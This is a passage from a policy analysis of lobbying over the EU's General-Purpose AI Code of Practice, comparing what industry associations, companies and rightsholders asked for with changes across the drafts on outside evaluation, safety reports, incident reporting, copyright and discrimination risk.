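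The investigation found 15 American companies on the reported invitation list for the provider workshops, nearly half of the total. Sources said that participants had not received the minutes the AI Office had promised. The Commission had repeated that promise in December 2024, writing that minutes "will be shared". If the sources are right, other participants didn't know what providers had told the chairs and so could not respond to it.

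In the working groups, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, a polling tool, and could vote for each other's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. There was no chat, and participants could not unmute themselves. The deadline to apply for a speaking slot sometimes passed before the document under discussion had arrived. The Commission's description of "verbal feedback" could still be accurate if only a few people got a slot.

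Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, a federation of writers' associations, told the investigators that she had asked for a full list of individual participants but had not received one. To find allies, she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Large technology associations would have had less trouble, because their members already knew each other. The federation called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

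The investigators also looked at the three organisations the AI Office had hired to support the drafting. Wavestone, a French consultancy, helped companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought the Italian consultancy Intellera. The paying corporate members of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

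According to insiders, the contractors collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. This matters especially to associations, because written comments were their main way to reach the drafters. Whoever condenses 354 submissions has some control over which points a busy chair notices. But the investigation gives no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

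Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of favouritism, telling Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that every participant could contribute on equal terms and by the same routes. The second claim is hard to accept because the Commission's own pages describe workshops for providers alone. The Commission could have argued more convincingly that the AI Act singles out providers, and that they must follow the rules and know the technology best. With the third draft, the Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to a workshop of their own. By then, according to a participant from the rights group Article 19, only minor changes were possible.

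Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were clearly outnumbered. If 15 companies were nearly half of the invited providers, then only a little over 30 of the nearly 400 organisations admitted by the AI Office were providers. But participants did not vote on the text, so this was little disadvantage to providers except when participants voted on Slido for the questions they wanted the chairs to answer. An hour in a small meeting with the chairs probably gave a provider more influence than a few hundred extra Slido votes would have.

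Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some in civil society praised the process as inclusive but saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers. Small industry associations face these barriers as much as small charities do.

The investigation is about large companies and does not show that industry associations had privileged access. CCIA Europe formally had the same access as Article 19. Both could attend the working groups and fill in the surveys, but neither could attend the provider workshops. However, some of CCIA Europe's members could attend those workshops, which gave it an advantage.

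### Routes around the official process

Associations also created their own opportunities to present their views. In August 2024 CCIA published *The AIA Code of Practice*, a legal paper by two lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini (Padova and Thess, 2024). It made ten recommendations, several of them about procedure. Padova and Thess argued that Article 56 of the AI Act gives providers a stronger position than other stakeholders, and that the AI Office should reflect this in providers' opportunities to comment and in the weight it gave their comments. They also wanted clear milestones, with enough time for participants to coordinate internally, which an association needs even more than a company does.

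The paper can't have prompted the provider workshops, because the AI Office had already announced them in its call of 30 July. But the paper gave CCIA a legal argument for defending the workshops and for asking that they be given more weight.

CCIA Europe put that argument to a wider audience at a roundtable on 16 October, a week before the first provider workshop. According to CCIA's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), the event brought together leading AI companies, including many outside its membership, with academics, civil society, governments and EU institutions. Yann Padova, who co-wrote the paper, said that providers were only 5% of the participants and that their expertise "must take priority". He also objected to third-party audits and to discussions of copyright law and internal risk management, and warned against handing the AI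 Office's core tasks to consultants. The campaign groups, whose aims were nearly opposite, later attacked the use of consultants too.

If a single company had held such an event, its competitors might well have stayed away. Associations are good at bringing people together, and hosting the event let CCIA choose the speaker and the subject. The public record is a press release, which does not list who attended or report what the officials said in reply.

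Associations could also go through national governments. The campaign groups obtained a paper that BusinessEurope, the confederation of national business federations, had submitted to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy. In it, BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter for the code's success. Bouwen's results suggest that a national ministry would usually rather hear from its own country's industry than from a European confederation. BusinessEurope may have approached the ministry anyway because ministries could raise its concerns with the chairs through the AI Board, where the confederation had no seat.

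Some national routes are better documented than the Brussels process. Germany's lobby register, for example, contains *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a short paper attacking the second draft as overly prescriptive. It describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society", a misleading label for experts the AI Office had selected for their independence. A ministry that had not followed the drafting might have believed this description, but because the paper is public, others can correct it.

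### Records that would make access checkable

The AI Office could publish much of the missing information with little effort. A log of private meetings can be as simple as Peukert's list, which gives a date, an organisation and a subject. If all the drafters and the responsible officials had kept one, researchers could compare associations with companies across the whole code, not just on copyright. A useful log would also include refused meeting requests and the names of any member companies that attend with an association.

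Written submissions should be published under the submitting organisation's name, with trade secrets removed. The European Commission evidently considers such disclosure practical, since it published working group minutes and a list of participants for the later code on labelling AI-generated content. Similar concerns have arisen over standards. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a complaint that the committee writing Europe's AI standards did not disclose its members, their interests or its minutes.

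One argument for some secrecy is that a provider's engineers may speak more openly about security weaknesses if nobody will quote them. Provider workshops are useful largely because of that openness. Minutes can protect it by omitting sensitive details while still listing the companies present, the measures they discussed and the changes they asked for. The AI Office could also release fuller minutes after the code is final. The chairs have signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

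Contractors should disclose their relevant clients and keep the original comments alongside their summaries, so that an association can check whether the summary includes its point. The drafting body should also record who received each version of the text and when, including unpublished versions. In June 2025, after the surveys had closed but before the final text was published, this record would have been the best evidence of who could still ask for a change.

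## Comparing what associations asked for with each draft

The AI Office published three drafts of the GPAI Code and a final text, so anyone can check whether a clause an association objected to became weaker in later versions. A demand can only have affected versions published after it. The comparison works better on single provisions than on the Code as a whole. The provisions on outside model evaluation, reporting to the AI Office and copyright are good test cases because they all changed considerably between November 2024 and July 2025, and not always in the same direction.

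### What the associations asked for

Yann Padova raised the objections to outside evaluation and copyright rules at CCIA's roundtable in October 2024, before the first draft came out. CCIA Europe repeated both in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), a press release from 19 December, the day the second draft came out. It said that EU lawmakers had already rejected "mandatory third-party assessment" when they negotiated the AI Act, and that the "far-reaching copyright measures" went far beyond the Act's scope. It also opposed treating smaller and larger developers differently, and warned that developers might not adhere to the Code unless it was greatly improved.

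After the third draft, the law firm Slaughter and May reported that some technology industry bodies still saw "serious issues" with copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments.

The joint statements of April and May 2025 are hard to compare with a draft because they made a general call for simplicity, which almost any shorter version would satisfy. CCIA Europe's objection to mandatory assessment is much easier to check, since the final Code either requires assessment or doesn't.

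Rightsholders' associations wanted stricter copyright measures and had little reason to get involved in the Safety and Security chapter. The opposition to the technology associations on outside evaluation came from civil society and researchers.

### Outside evaluation before launch

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) would have required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of any model with systemic risk. The testers could include the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The drafters did not define "sufficient", and they listed the meaning of "appropriate" as an open question.

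CCIA Europe had a reasonable legal point. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted at the time that the AI Act does not provide for external audits of this kind. Recital 114 mentions external testing, but as an alternative to internal testing.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful version for tracing influence because the drafters added notes explaining many of their changes. They narrowed the duty to have "qualified external assessors" carry out parts of the risk assessment. The duty would apply only if the provider could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment.

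According to the drafters' note, some respondents wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers said there were still few competent assessors and the measure might turn into a system of official approval before launch. The drafters responded by clarifying that providers could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and that the results would go into a report due only at launch. They also defined who counts as a qualified assessor, as every group had asked.

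The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made outside assessment the default again. Before launching a model, signatories would have independent outsiders evaluate it and assess its systemic risks, unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe".

The final wording is in an appendix to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own evaluations, again with two exceptions.

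The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, the model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Minor gains in capability don't count if they leave the risk materially unchanged. A model released before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference if nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. This exception should cover many smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, but it is much less likely to cover a new flagship, which a company releases because it is more capable.

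The other exception applies when a provider looks for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint any. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Technology associations lost on their main demand. The Code still contains the external evaluation duty that CCIA Europe wanted removed in December 2024, which is presumably why CCIA Europe still objected to external evaluations in July 2025. But the duty did become narrower. Until the third draft, outsiders were supposed to assess systemic risk, which includes judging how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and how likely that is. In the final text, they only have to evaluate the model. BSA also had reason to welcome an added qualification for evaluators, who must now agree to protect confidential business information if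 they need access to it.

### Outside evaluation after launch

According to the drafters' note to the second draft, few respondents had objected to evaluation after launch. Over the next seven months, the code's requirements for it became much more demanding.

The first draft only required signatories to "enable meaningful independent testing" after deployment, as appropriate. The final text requires them to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. They must also provide access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to any chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning the model writes before answering). Models that qualify as similarly safe are also exempt from these requirements.

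A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. An indicator in the second draft gave companies 60 days' notice.

Giving outsiders free access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards is arguably a bigger concession than a contract with one evaluator chosen by the company. An association that looked only at testing before launch would miss it. Companies may have objected to this access privately or in later surveys, but CCIA Europe did not complain about it publicly in December 2024 or name it in its public complaints in July 2025.

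### Safety reports and incidents

Industry's clearest success concerns the deadline for sending risk reports to the AI Office. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a provider has to write a report on the risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. Under the first draft, signatories would send these reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before placing a new model on the market.

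Providers worried that this implied a need for approval. In the second draft, the drafters changed the deadline to "by the time they place" the model on the market and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. Their note gives the providers' concern as the reason for the change.

The final text of July 2025 keeps the same deadline but allows an extension. A signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory immediately provides an interim report that includes its reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office may therefore receive the full report up to three weeks after launch, whereas the November 2024 draft required it before launch.

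The AI Office should have a signatory's general safety framework about a week before a model launches. Samwald and colleagues require the signatory to confirm the framework at least two weeks before launch and to share it within five business days of confirming it. But the framework describes how the company manages risk in general, and won't contain the new model's test results.

The publication requirements also became looser after providers complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The second draft let providers remove sensitive commercial information and use model cards, the summaries that developers usually release with a model. The final text requires signatories to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

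Incident reporting became stricter over the same period. A serious incident is one in which a model contributes to, for example, a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The drafters' note to the second draft describes respondents as positive about the measure but in need of more clarity. At that point signatories had to report "without undue delay", a phrase taken from the Act. The final text has deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

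- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances, but they apply even if a company only reasonably suspects that the model was involved. Companies must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and keep their records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft.

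Anyone who had asked for clarity got it, though perhaps not in the form they had hoped for. A company can more easily dispute whether it reported "without undue delay" than whether it missed a two-day deadline. The provisions on near misses, in which a serious incident almost happened, became weaker. The first draft required processes for reporting them, and the second only encouraged companies to report them. The final text includes them as supporting information in reports on incidents that did happen, and as a possible reason for a company to review its own safety measures.

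### Copyright

The copyright measures have the most complicated history, because two sets of associations wanted opposite things and each won some of the time. One measure hardly changed, and every version requires signatories to use web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell crawlers to stay away. The table traces five other measures across the drafts.

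| Measure | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about crawlers and opt-outs | "will make public" | "commit to making public" | "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain it | Must make it public |
| Pirate sites | "reasonable measures" to exclude them | "reasonable and proportionate measures" to exclude "widely known" ones | "reasonable efforts" to exclude those recognised by courts or authorities | Must exclude those recognised by courts or authorities |
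| Datasets from third parties | "reasonable copyright due diligence" | Due diligence, with assurances and sample checks | "reasonable efforts" to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Complaints from rightsholders | "encouraged" to accept them | Must accept them, except smaller companies | Must accept them | Must accept them and act on them |
| Keeping opted-out sites visible in search results | "will take appropriate measures" | "encouraged" | "encouraged" | "encouraged" |

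Most of the losses for rightsholders came with the third draft in March 2025. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, pointed out that the draft no longer required companies to publish information about their crawlers, and that for third-party datasets they only had to ask about robots.txt. Under the second draft, a company would have had to ask the supplier for assurances about the data's copyright status, and examine random samples if those assurances were insufficient.

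The Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen called the measures "further diluted" and was most concerned about pirate sites. In its *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the group argued that there are so many of these sites, and court cases take so long, that developers could collect almost any book, film or game from a site no court had yet ruled on. This is a worst case, because the Code does not make such copying lawful and a developer could still face a copyright claim. But the group was right that the Code had been weakened, because the second draft required companies to avoid well-known pirate sites whether or not a court had ruled on them.

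COMMUNIA largely agreed with rightsholders, although it campaigns for the public domain. Its *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), published ten days after the third draft, said that the drafters had toned down the chapter's ambitions "quite a bit" but had made improvements for open-source developers. COMMUNIA found it curious that most measures now dealt only with data from web crawling. Two weeks later, COMMUNIA (2025) added that transparency had "regressed", because the third draft only encouraged companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which the second draft had required.

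The final text restored some of the copyright provisions lost in earlier drafts. Bristows, another law firm, lists public information about crawlers among the requirements. The measure on pirate sites no longer includes the words "reasonable efforts", although it still covers only officially recognised sites. Companies now also have to handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. The drafters did not restore the check on third-party datasets and only noted that copyright law still applies to such data.

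CCIA Europe said that the copyright section "has worsened". From a model developer's point of view, it had worsened since the third draft. But CCIA Europe also described complaint handling, requirements for search engines and processes for new opt-out methods as "new" measures, although the first draft had covered all three eight months earlier. Of these, only complaint handling had become steadily stricter, while the other two had become softer. Signatories with a search engine originally had to make sure that a site's opt-out from crawling did not hurt its place in search results, and signatories had to join talks on opt-out standards if the Commission invited them. The final text only encourages both.

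On copyright, developers won on third-party datasets and on which pirate sites to avoid, while rightsholders won on complaints and regained the information about crawlers. Either side can sincerely say it lost, but that claim may depend on which draft it uses as a baseline.

### Why counting cautious words is not enough

Counting phrases such as "reasonable efforts", "appropriate" and "encouraged" in each version is a quick way to check whether a code has become weaker. This catches some real changes, like the move from "will" to "encouraged" on search results, but fails on several of the measures above.

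Counting cautious phrases can make a draft with fewer duties look stricter. For example, the second draft's measure on checking third-party datasets contains "reasonable and proportionate efforts" three times, while the third draft's version contains "reasonable efforts" once. The count fell because the third draft removed duties. Companies previously had to make reasonable efforts to obtain assurances, test their plausibility and examine samples, but now only had to make reasonable efforts to find out about robots.txt.

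A new draft can also make a commitment firmer but narrower. The second draft would have committed signatories to "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure that they had lawful access to protected works. The third draft instead committed them, without that qualification, not to circumvent technical protections such as paywalls. This is easier to enforce, but it doesn't cover pirated books on open websites, where there is no paywall to circumvent.

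Some vague-looking words have definitions, too. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can't meet that definition just by doing what is convenient. Their glossary also places "state of the art" beyond best practice, so the term sets a higher standard, and a word count that treats it as padding would be wrong.

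### A rule for scoring the changes

A better method is to score each version of a measure by what it makes a company do. A simple rule gives up to one point for each of these, with half points allowed:

- **Binding:** 1 if signatories must do it, ½ if the duty has substantial exceptions or asks only for efforts, 0 if it is optional.
- **Precise:** 1 if an outsider could tell whether a company had done it, 0 if the key terms have no clear meaning.
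- **Independently checked:** 1 if the AI Office, an outside evaluator or the public sees the result in time to react, ½ if they see it late or in part, 0 if only the company does.

The total runs from 0 to 3. The association's demand gets a score as well, as if the drafters had adopted it in full. The share of the demand that the association won is then

$$\text{share won} = \frac{\text{earlier draft} - \text{final text}}{\text{earlier draft} - \text{demand}}$$

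A result of 0% means that the score did not move towards the demand, 100% means that it moved all the way, and a negative result means that it moved away. The formula also works for rightsholders, whose demands score higher than the earlier draft. It is undefined if the demand and the earlier draft have the same score, because the denominator is then zero. Political scientists call this kind of measure preference attainment.

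The author assigned the scores below, and another reader could defend different ones. CCIA Europe's objections to outside assessment and to "far-reaching" copyright measures are counted as demands to drop those measures. For the safety report, the score is based on the demand that providers made.

| Measure | Earlier draft | Demand | Final text | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before launch | 2.5 (second) | 0 | 2.5 | 0% |
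| Safety report before launch | 3 (first) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Public information about crawlers | 3 (second) | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Checks on third-party datasets | 1.5 (second) | 0 | 0 | 100% |

For outside evaluation, the second draft gets 1 each for precision and independent checking, but only ½ for binding because the requirement had conditions. The final text gets the same scores, so the share won is (2.5 − 2.5) / (2.5 − 0), or 0%. The safety report loses half a point for checking because the AI Office no longer sees it before launch, which is the change providers wanted. The dataset measure gets 1 for precision, 0 for checking, and ½ for binding because it required only efforts.

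Small, defensible changes to the scoring can alter the results substantially. Under the final text, the provider first decides whether its own model is similarly safe, so a stricter scorer might give outside evaluation 0 for binding instead of ½. The final score would then drop to 2, and the share won would rise from 0% to (2.5 − 2) / 2.5, or 20%. CCIA Europe might also have accepted a looser duty, since in July 2025 it called the measure too prescriptive but did not call for its removal. If that looser duty scores 1.5, the share won rises further to (2.5 − 2) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 50%.

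The percentage is even more sensitive to scoring when the demand is narrow. If the option to send the safety report three weeks late lowers the final text's score by another half point, providers won (3 − 2) / (3 − 2.5), or 200% of what they asked for. That figure makes some sense because the drafters did go further than the original concern required, but it doesn't mean providers had twice the influence.

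The result also depends on which drafts are compared. For outside evaluation, the first draft scores only 2 because its terms are undefined, so measuring from that draft gives (2 − 2.5) / (2 − 0), or −25%. For information about crawlers, the third draft scores about 1.5, so a calculation in March 2025 would have shown that technology associations had won half of their demand. Four months later, the same calculation would have shown that they had won none of it.

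The rule also doesn't capture how much a measure covers, and half points can't fix that. On pirate sites, the score rises from the second draft to the final text because the duty became firmer and an official list is more precise than "widely known", yet the number of sites that companies have to avoid almost certainly fell. On outside evaluation, the final score doesn't reflect the reduction from risk assessment to model evaluation. Each measure's coverage therefore needs its own note next to the score.

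Four separate results, each with a range, are more useful than an average showing that industry won 50%, because averaging the column gives the date of a report the same weight as the existence of outside evaluation. On any reasonable scoring, the technology side did well on the timing of reports and on datasets, and much less well on outside evaluation and crawler information.

### Whether the measures go beyond existing practice

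These scores describe the text. Stringency depends on what companies already do, so a measure can score 3 and change nothing.

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling and colleagues searched more than a dozen AI companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for passages that matched each safety measure in the third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

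This weakens the claim that the chapter as a whole was out of touch with how the industry works. But as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the companies already complied. A passage can be relevant to a measure and still fall well short of it, as when a company mentions that outsiders tested one of its models but doesn't promise to have the next one tested. A published policy also doesn't prove that staff follow it. And a finding about most measures may not hold for the few that associations fought hardest, which may well have the least precedent.

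The drafters also appealed to existing practice. Some respondents objected to having to estimate how much computing power a training run would use. The drafters kept the requirement, replying in their note to the second draft that companies were unlikely to start such an expensive run without a reasonable estimate. They made a similar argument for publishing model cards.

Even if companies already do most of what the Code contains, their associations may have objected so strongly because it reduces companies' freedom over testing. A company that has its models tested voluntarily can choose the evaluator, skip testing a release when time is short and keep an embarrassing result to itself. Under the Code, it has to explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator, or why it chose the one it did. The loss of that freedom may be most of the added burden, and comparing documents can't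 measure it.

The baseline can also change without any edit to the Code, because the final text defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Companies can therefore make the Code more or less demanding through what they agree among themselves.

### Whether a shorter text is clearer or weaker

The later versions are more compact. The second draft had 11 copyright measures and the third had six. The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. The drafters had also dropped the performance indicators by the final text.

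The chairs of the copyright group said their third draft kept the core of the earlier ones "in a simplified and clearer form". That is fair for much of the chapter. They combined several overlapping measures on web crawling into two, so a company's lawyers could find the relevant duty more quickly. CCIA Europe, a critic of the code, acknowledged in July that the safety measures had become clearer.

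Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advises companies, took nearly the opposite view of one part of the final text. It found that the drafters had removed detail on what companies should put in their risk frameworks and relied more on general principles, leaving "a lack of clarity". Its clients presumably want to know what to do, and a short text doesn't help them if it is unclear. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping for the market to settle on common requirements.

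Both views can be right about different clauses, so each duty has to be checked separately. Outside evaluation no longer has its own commitment, but it is still required in an appendix. Protection for employees who report risks was weakened more. In the third draft, signatories committed to "not retaliating against any worker" who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. In the final text, not retaliating is one of seven examples of what might indicate a healthy risk culture. Employees still have whatever protection EU whistleblower law gives them, but a company can sign the Code without specifically promising not to retaliate.

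## Separating the influence of associations from other causes

Under the scoring rule above, CCIA Europe scores 100% on third-party datasets because it got everything it wanted. But Google and Microsoft also complained, in confidential papers to member states that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have seen, that the early drafts' copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". The score would be the same whether the drafters listened to CCIA Europe, to the two companies, to a ministry that had read the companies' papers, or to none of them.

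An association can also have influence when its score is poor, because a measure that became stricter despite the association's lobbying may still be less strict than it would have been otherwise. Judging influence requires knowing what the drafters would have written if the association had not lobbied. Nobody can observe that, so researchers rely on three indirect methods.

### Three methods of attributing influence

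Preference attainment, the measure behind the scores, compares the outcome with what a group asked for. It needs only public documents, so a researcher can apply it to hundreds of groups and look for patterns. But it can't distinguish influence from luck on a single clause. An association that asks only for what the drafters already planned to do scores 100%. An association that starts with an extreme demand to leave room for bargaining scores badly, even if it gets the compromise it wanted. The method also misses anything that lobbying kept out of the first draft.

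Process tracing follows one decision through documents and interviews. The researcher establishes when an association made a request, whether it reached the people writing the text, and what they did with it. The deadline for safety reports in the GPAI Code is a good example, because the drafters explained in a note that they changed it in response to providers' concern about prior approval. But the note doesn't show whether an association had helped the providers make their case.

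An official document's mention of an association's comment is weak evidence of influence unless the text also changed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 US federal rules. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it had not changed the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court.

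Missing records are a bigger problem for process tracing, particularly while the GPAI Code's drafters are bound to secrecy. A researcher who finds no trace of an association can't tell whether it had no influence or lobbied in ways that left no record, such as by telephone.

The remaining method is to ask participants or outside experts who had influence. They may know about private contacts, such as a telephone call. But their answers partly measure reputation, and participants have reasons to distort their answers. Associations want members to think their fees were well spent, and officials would rather not admit that a lobbyist changed their minds.

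When an organisation reports that a code incorporated its recommendations, this is evidence that it found the final text agreeable, but hardly any evidence that it caused the wording. In July 2025, for example, the European policy committee of the ACM, a society of computing professionals, announced in ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code incorporated "several" of its recommendations. These included "re-calibrating scope" and compatibility with global standards, which many other participants could have requested. Partnership on AI's claim about its own recommendations is also a self-report, and industry associations issue similar ones.

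### How discrimination became an optional risk

The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to examine. Such discrimination could occur if many employers or public bodies relied on the same biased model to make decisions about people. The drafters then changed the status of this risk.

| Version | What signatories had to do about large-scale discrimination |
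|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Consider it as a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Always treat it as a systemic risk, if illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Consider it if reasonably foreseeable, and select it for assessment only if "specific to the high impact capabilities" of these models |
| Final text, July 2025 | Consider it when listing possible risks, and assess it further only if it passes a similar test |

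Google and Microsoft had both asked member states for the change that appeared in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the companies' papers and found that both made the request in identical words. The two groups don't date the papers, but the companies objected to the risk by the name it had in the second draft, so they almost certainly wrote between December and March.

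The companies made a specific request at the right time, and the drafters did what they wanted, so the companies' lobbying is an obvious possible cause of the change. But an association, the US government, member states, the Commission or the drafters' own reading of the law could also have produced it, and more than one of these causes could have contributed.

### Testing the rival explanations

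The US government's letter is the easiest cause to rule out. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 25 April 2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several governments to complain about the latest draft. *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) dates the letter to "the last few weeks". Discrimination was already optional in that draft, the third, so the letter can't have caused the change.

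But American pressure had started earlier. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned European countries against "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. Meyer (2025) reports in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, saw American pressure as a possible reason for the weaker draft. Benifei may be right about the general climate, but no public evidence shows that an American official raised the discrimination clause before March.

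The European Commission's competitiveness agenda may have made the drafters more receptive to industry's arguments, but it doesn't explain why they gave way on this clause in particular. The timing fits well. At the same summit, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen promised that the GPAI Code would not create "any extra burden", about a week after public criticism from Meta and Google, and the third draft then arrived nearly a month late. But if the Commission had pressed the drafters to make the Code lighter in general, they would probably have relaxed outside assessment too, since industry had fought it in public for months. Instead, they strengthened it. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an otherwise scathing review by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed that change.

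Member states could have passed on the companies' request. Google and Microsoft presumably sent them the papers for that purpose, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists meetings with member states' representatives. No public document shows a government asking for the change. Freedom-of-information requests to the ministries that received the papers might settle the matter, because a ministry's notes should show whether it asked for the change.

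The evidence that an association was involved is weaker. CCIA Europe's main public complaints in December 2024 concerned outside assessment and copyright, and the two joint statements came after the third draft. The identical wording could still have come from an association. Google and Microsoft were both on the 2021 member lists of three Brussels technology associations, any of which could have circulated a model text. But a law firm or consultant could have done the same, or one company could have sent its paper to the other.

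A dispute over data centres shows how hard it is to identify who wrote a proposal. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, Microsoft and the association DigitalEurope proposed identical amendments to keep information about individual data centres confidential, and the Commission copied them into EU rules. AlgorithmWatch calls Microsoft the ghostwriter, which may well be right, but the matching texts don't show whether Microsoft or DigitalEurope wrote the amendments. If Microsoft's staff helped to draft DigitalEurope's position, the question may have no clear answer.

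The same comparison also shows a gap in the evidence on discrimination. For data centres, the lobbyists' wording ended up in the law, which is very strong evidence that lobbying changed the text. For discrimination, the investigators found matching wording in papers from Google and Microsoft. The match proves that the two companies coordinated or had a common source, but the investigators have not shown that the drafters copied the wording.

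These model providers remain the best-documented outside influence on the change. They requested exactly this change before it was made, and they could repeat the request in the workshops that model providers had with the drafters. There is no record of what they told the drafters about discrimination, or of how many submissions on the second draft took either side.

### The drafters' own reading of the law

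The drafters also had a legal reason to make the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An unusually persuasive model creates a risk of manipulation that weaker models don't. Weaker models can discriminate too, so discrimination arguably falls outside the definition.

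The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already showed signs of this problem. The drafters described large-scale manipulation as specific to high-impact capabilities, but attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies. The AI Office noted in the draft that the definition of systemic risk had to be the same for every provider, including those that didn't sign, and that the list might therefore belong in its own guidelines. Both passages were in the second draft, so Google's and Microsoft's objections to that draft can't have prompted them.

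The third draft also loosened the treatment of many other risks. The second had required signatories to consider a further set of risks, including privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material. The third listed these and discrimination only "for potential consideration". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* calls the list "shockingly broad". A change on that scale looks more like the drafters applying a general principle than doing two companies a favour.

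But the drafters were using the same legal definition in December, when they made assessing discrimination risks mandatory, so the definition alone can't explain why they had changed their minds by March. They said other laws, including data protection law and the Digital Services Act, address these risks better. CDT replied that many of the AI Act's other duties apply to finished AI systems and not to the models inside them, and that the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

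The most likely explanation is that lobbying by Google and Microsoft reinforced a legal doubt the drafters already had. Both companies argued that the Code went "beyond the scope of the AI Act". CCIA Europe had made the same general argument about other measures, so it may have contributed indirectly, but no public evidence links it to the discrimination clause. If this account is right, the companies influenced the text by giving the drafters an argument they found convincing. People who agree with that argument will find this much less troubling than people who think the drafters misread the Act.

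### Pressure from members of the European Parliament

Several of the Act's negotiators thought the drafters had misread it. On 25 March 2025, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that voluntary assessment of these risks "was never the intention". Seven current and former members of the European Parliament signed the letter, along with Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister who had negotiated for the member states. Corporate Europe Observatory incorrectly puts the number of current and former members at eight.

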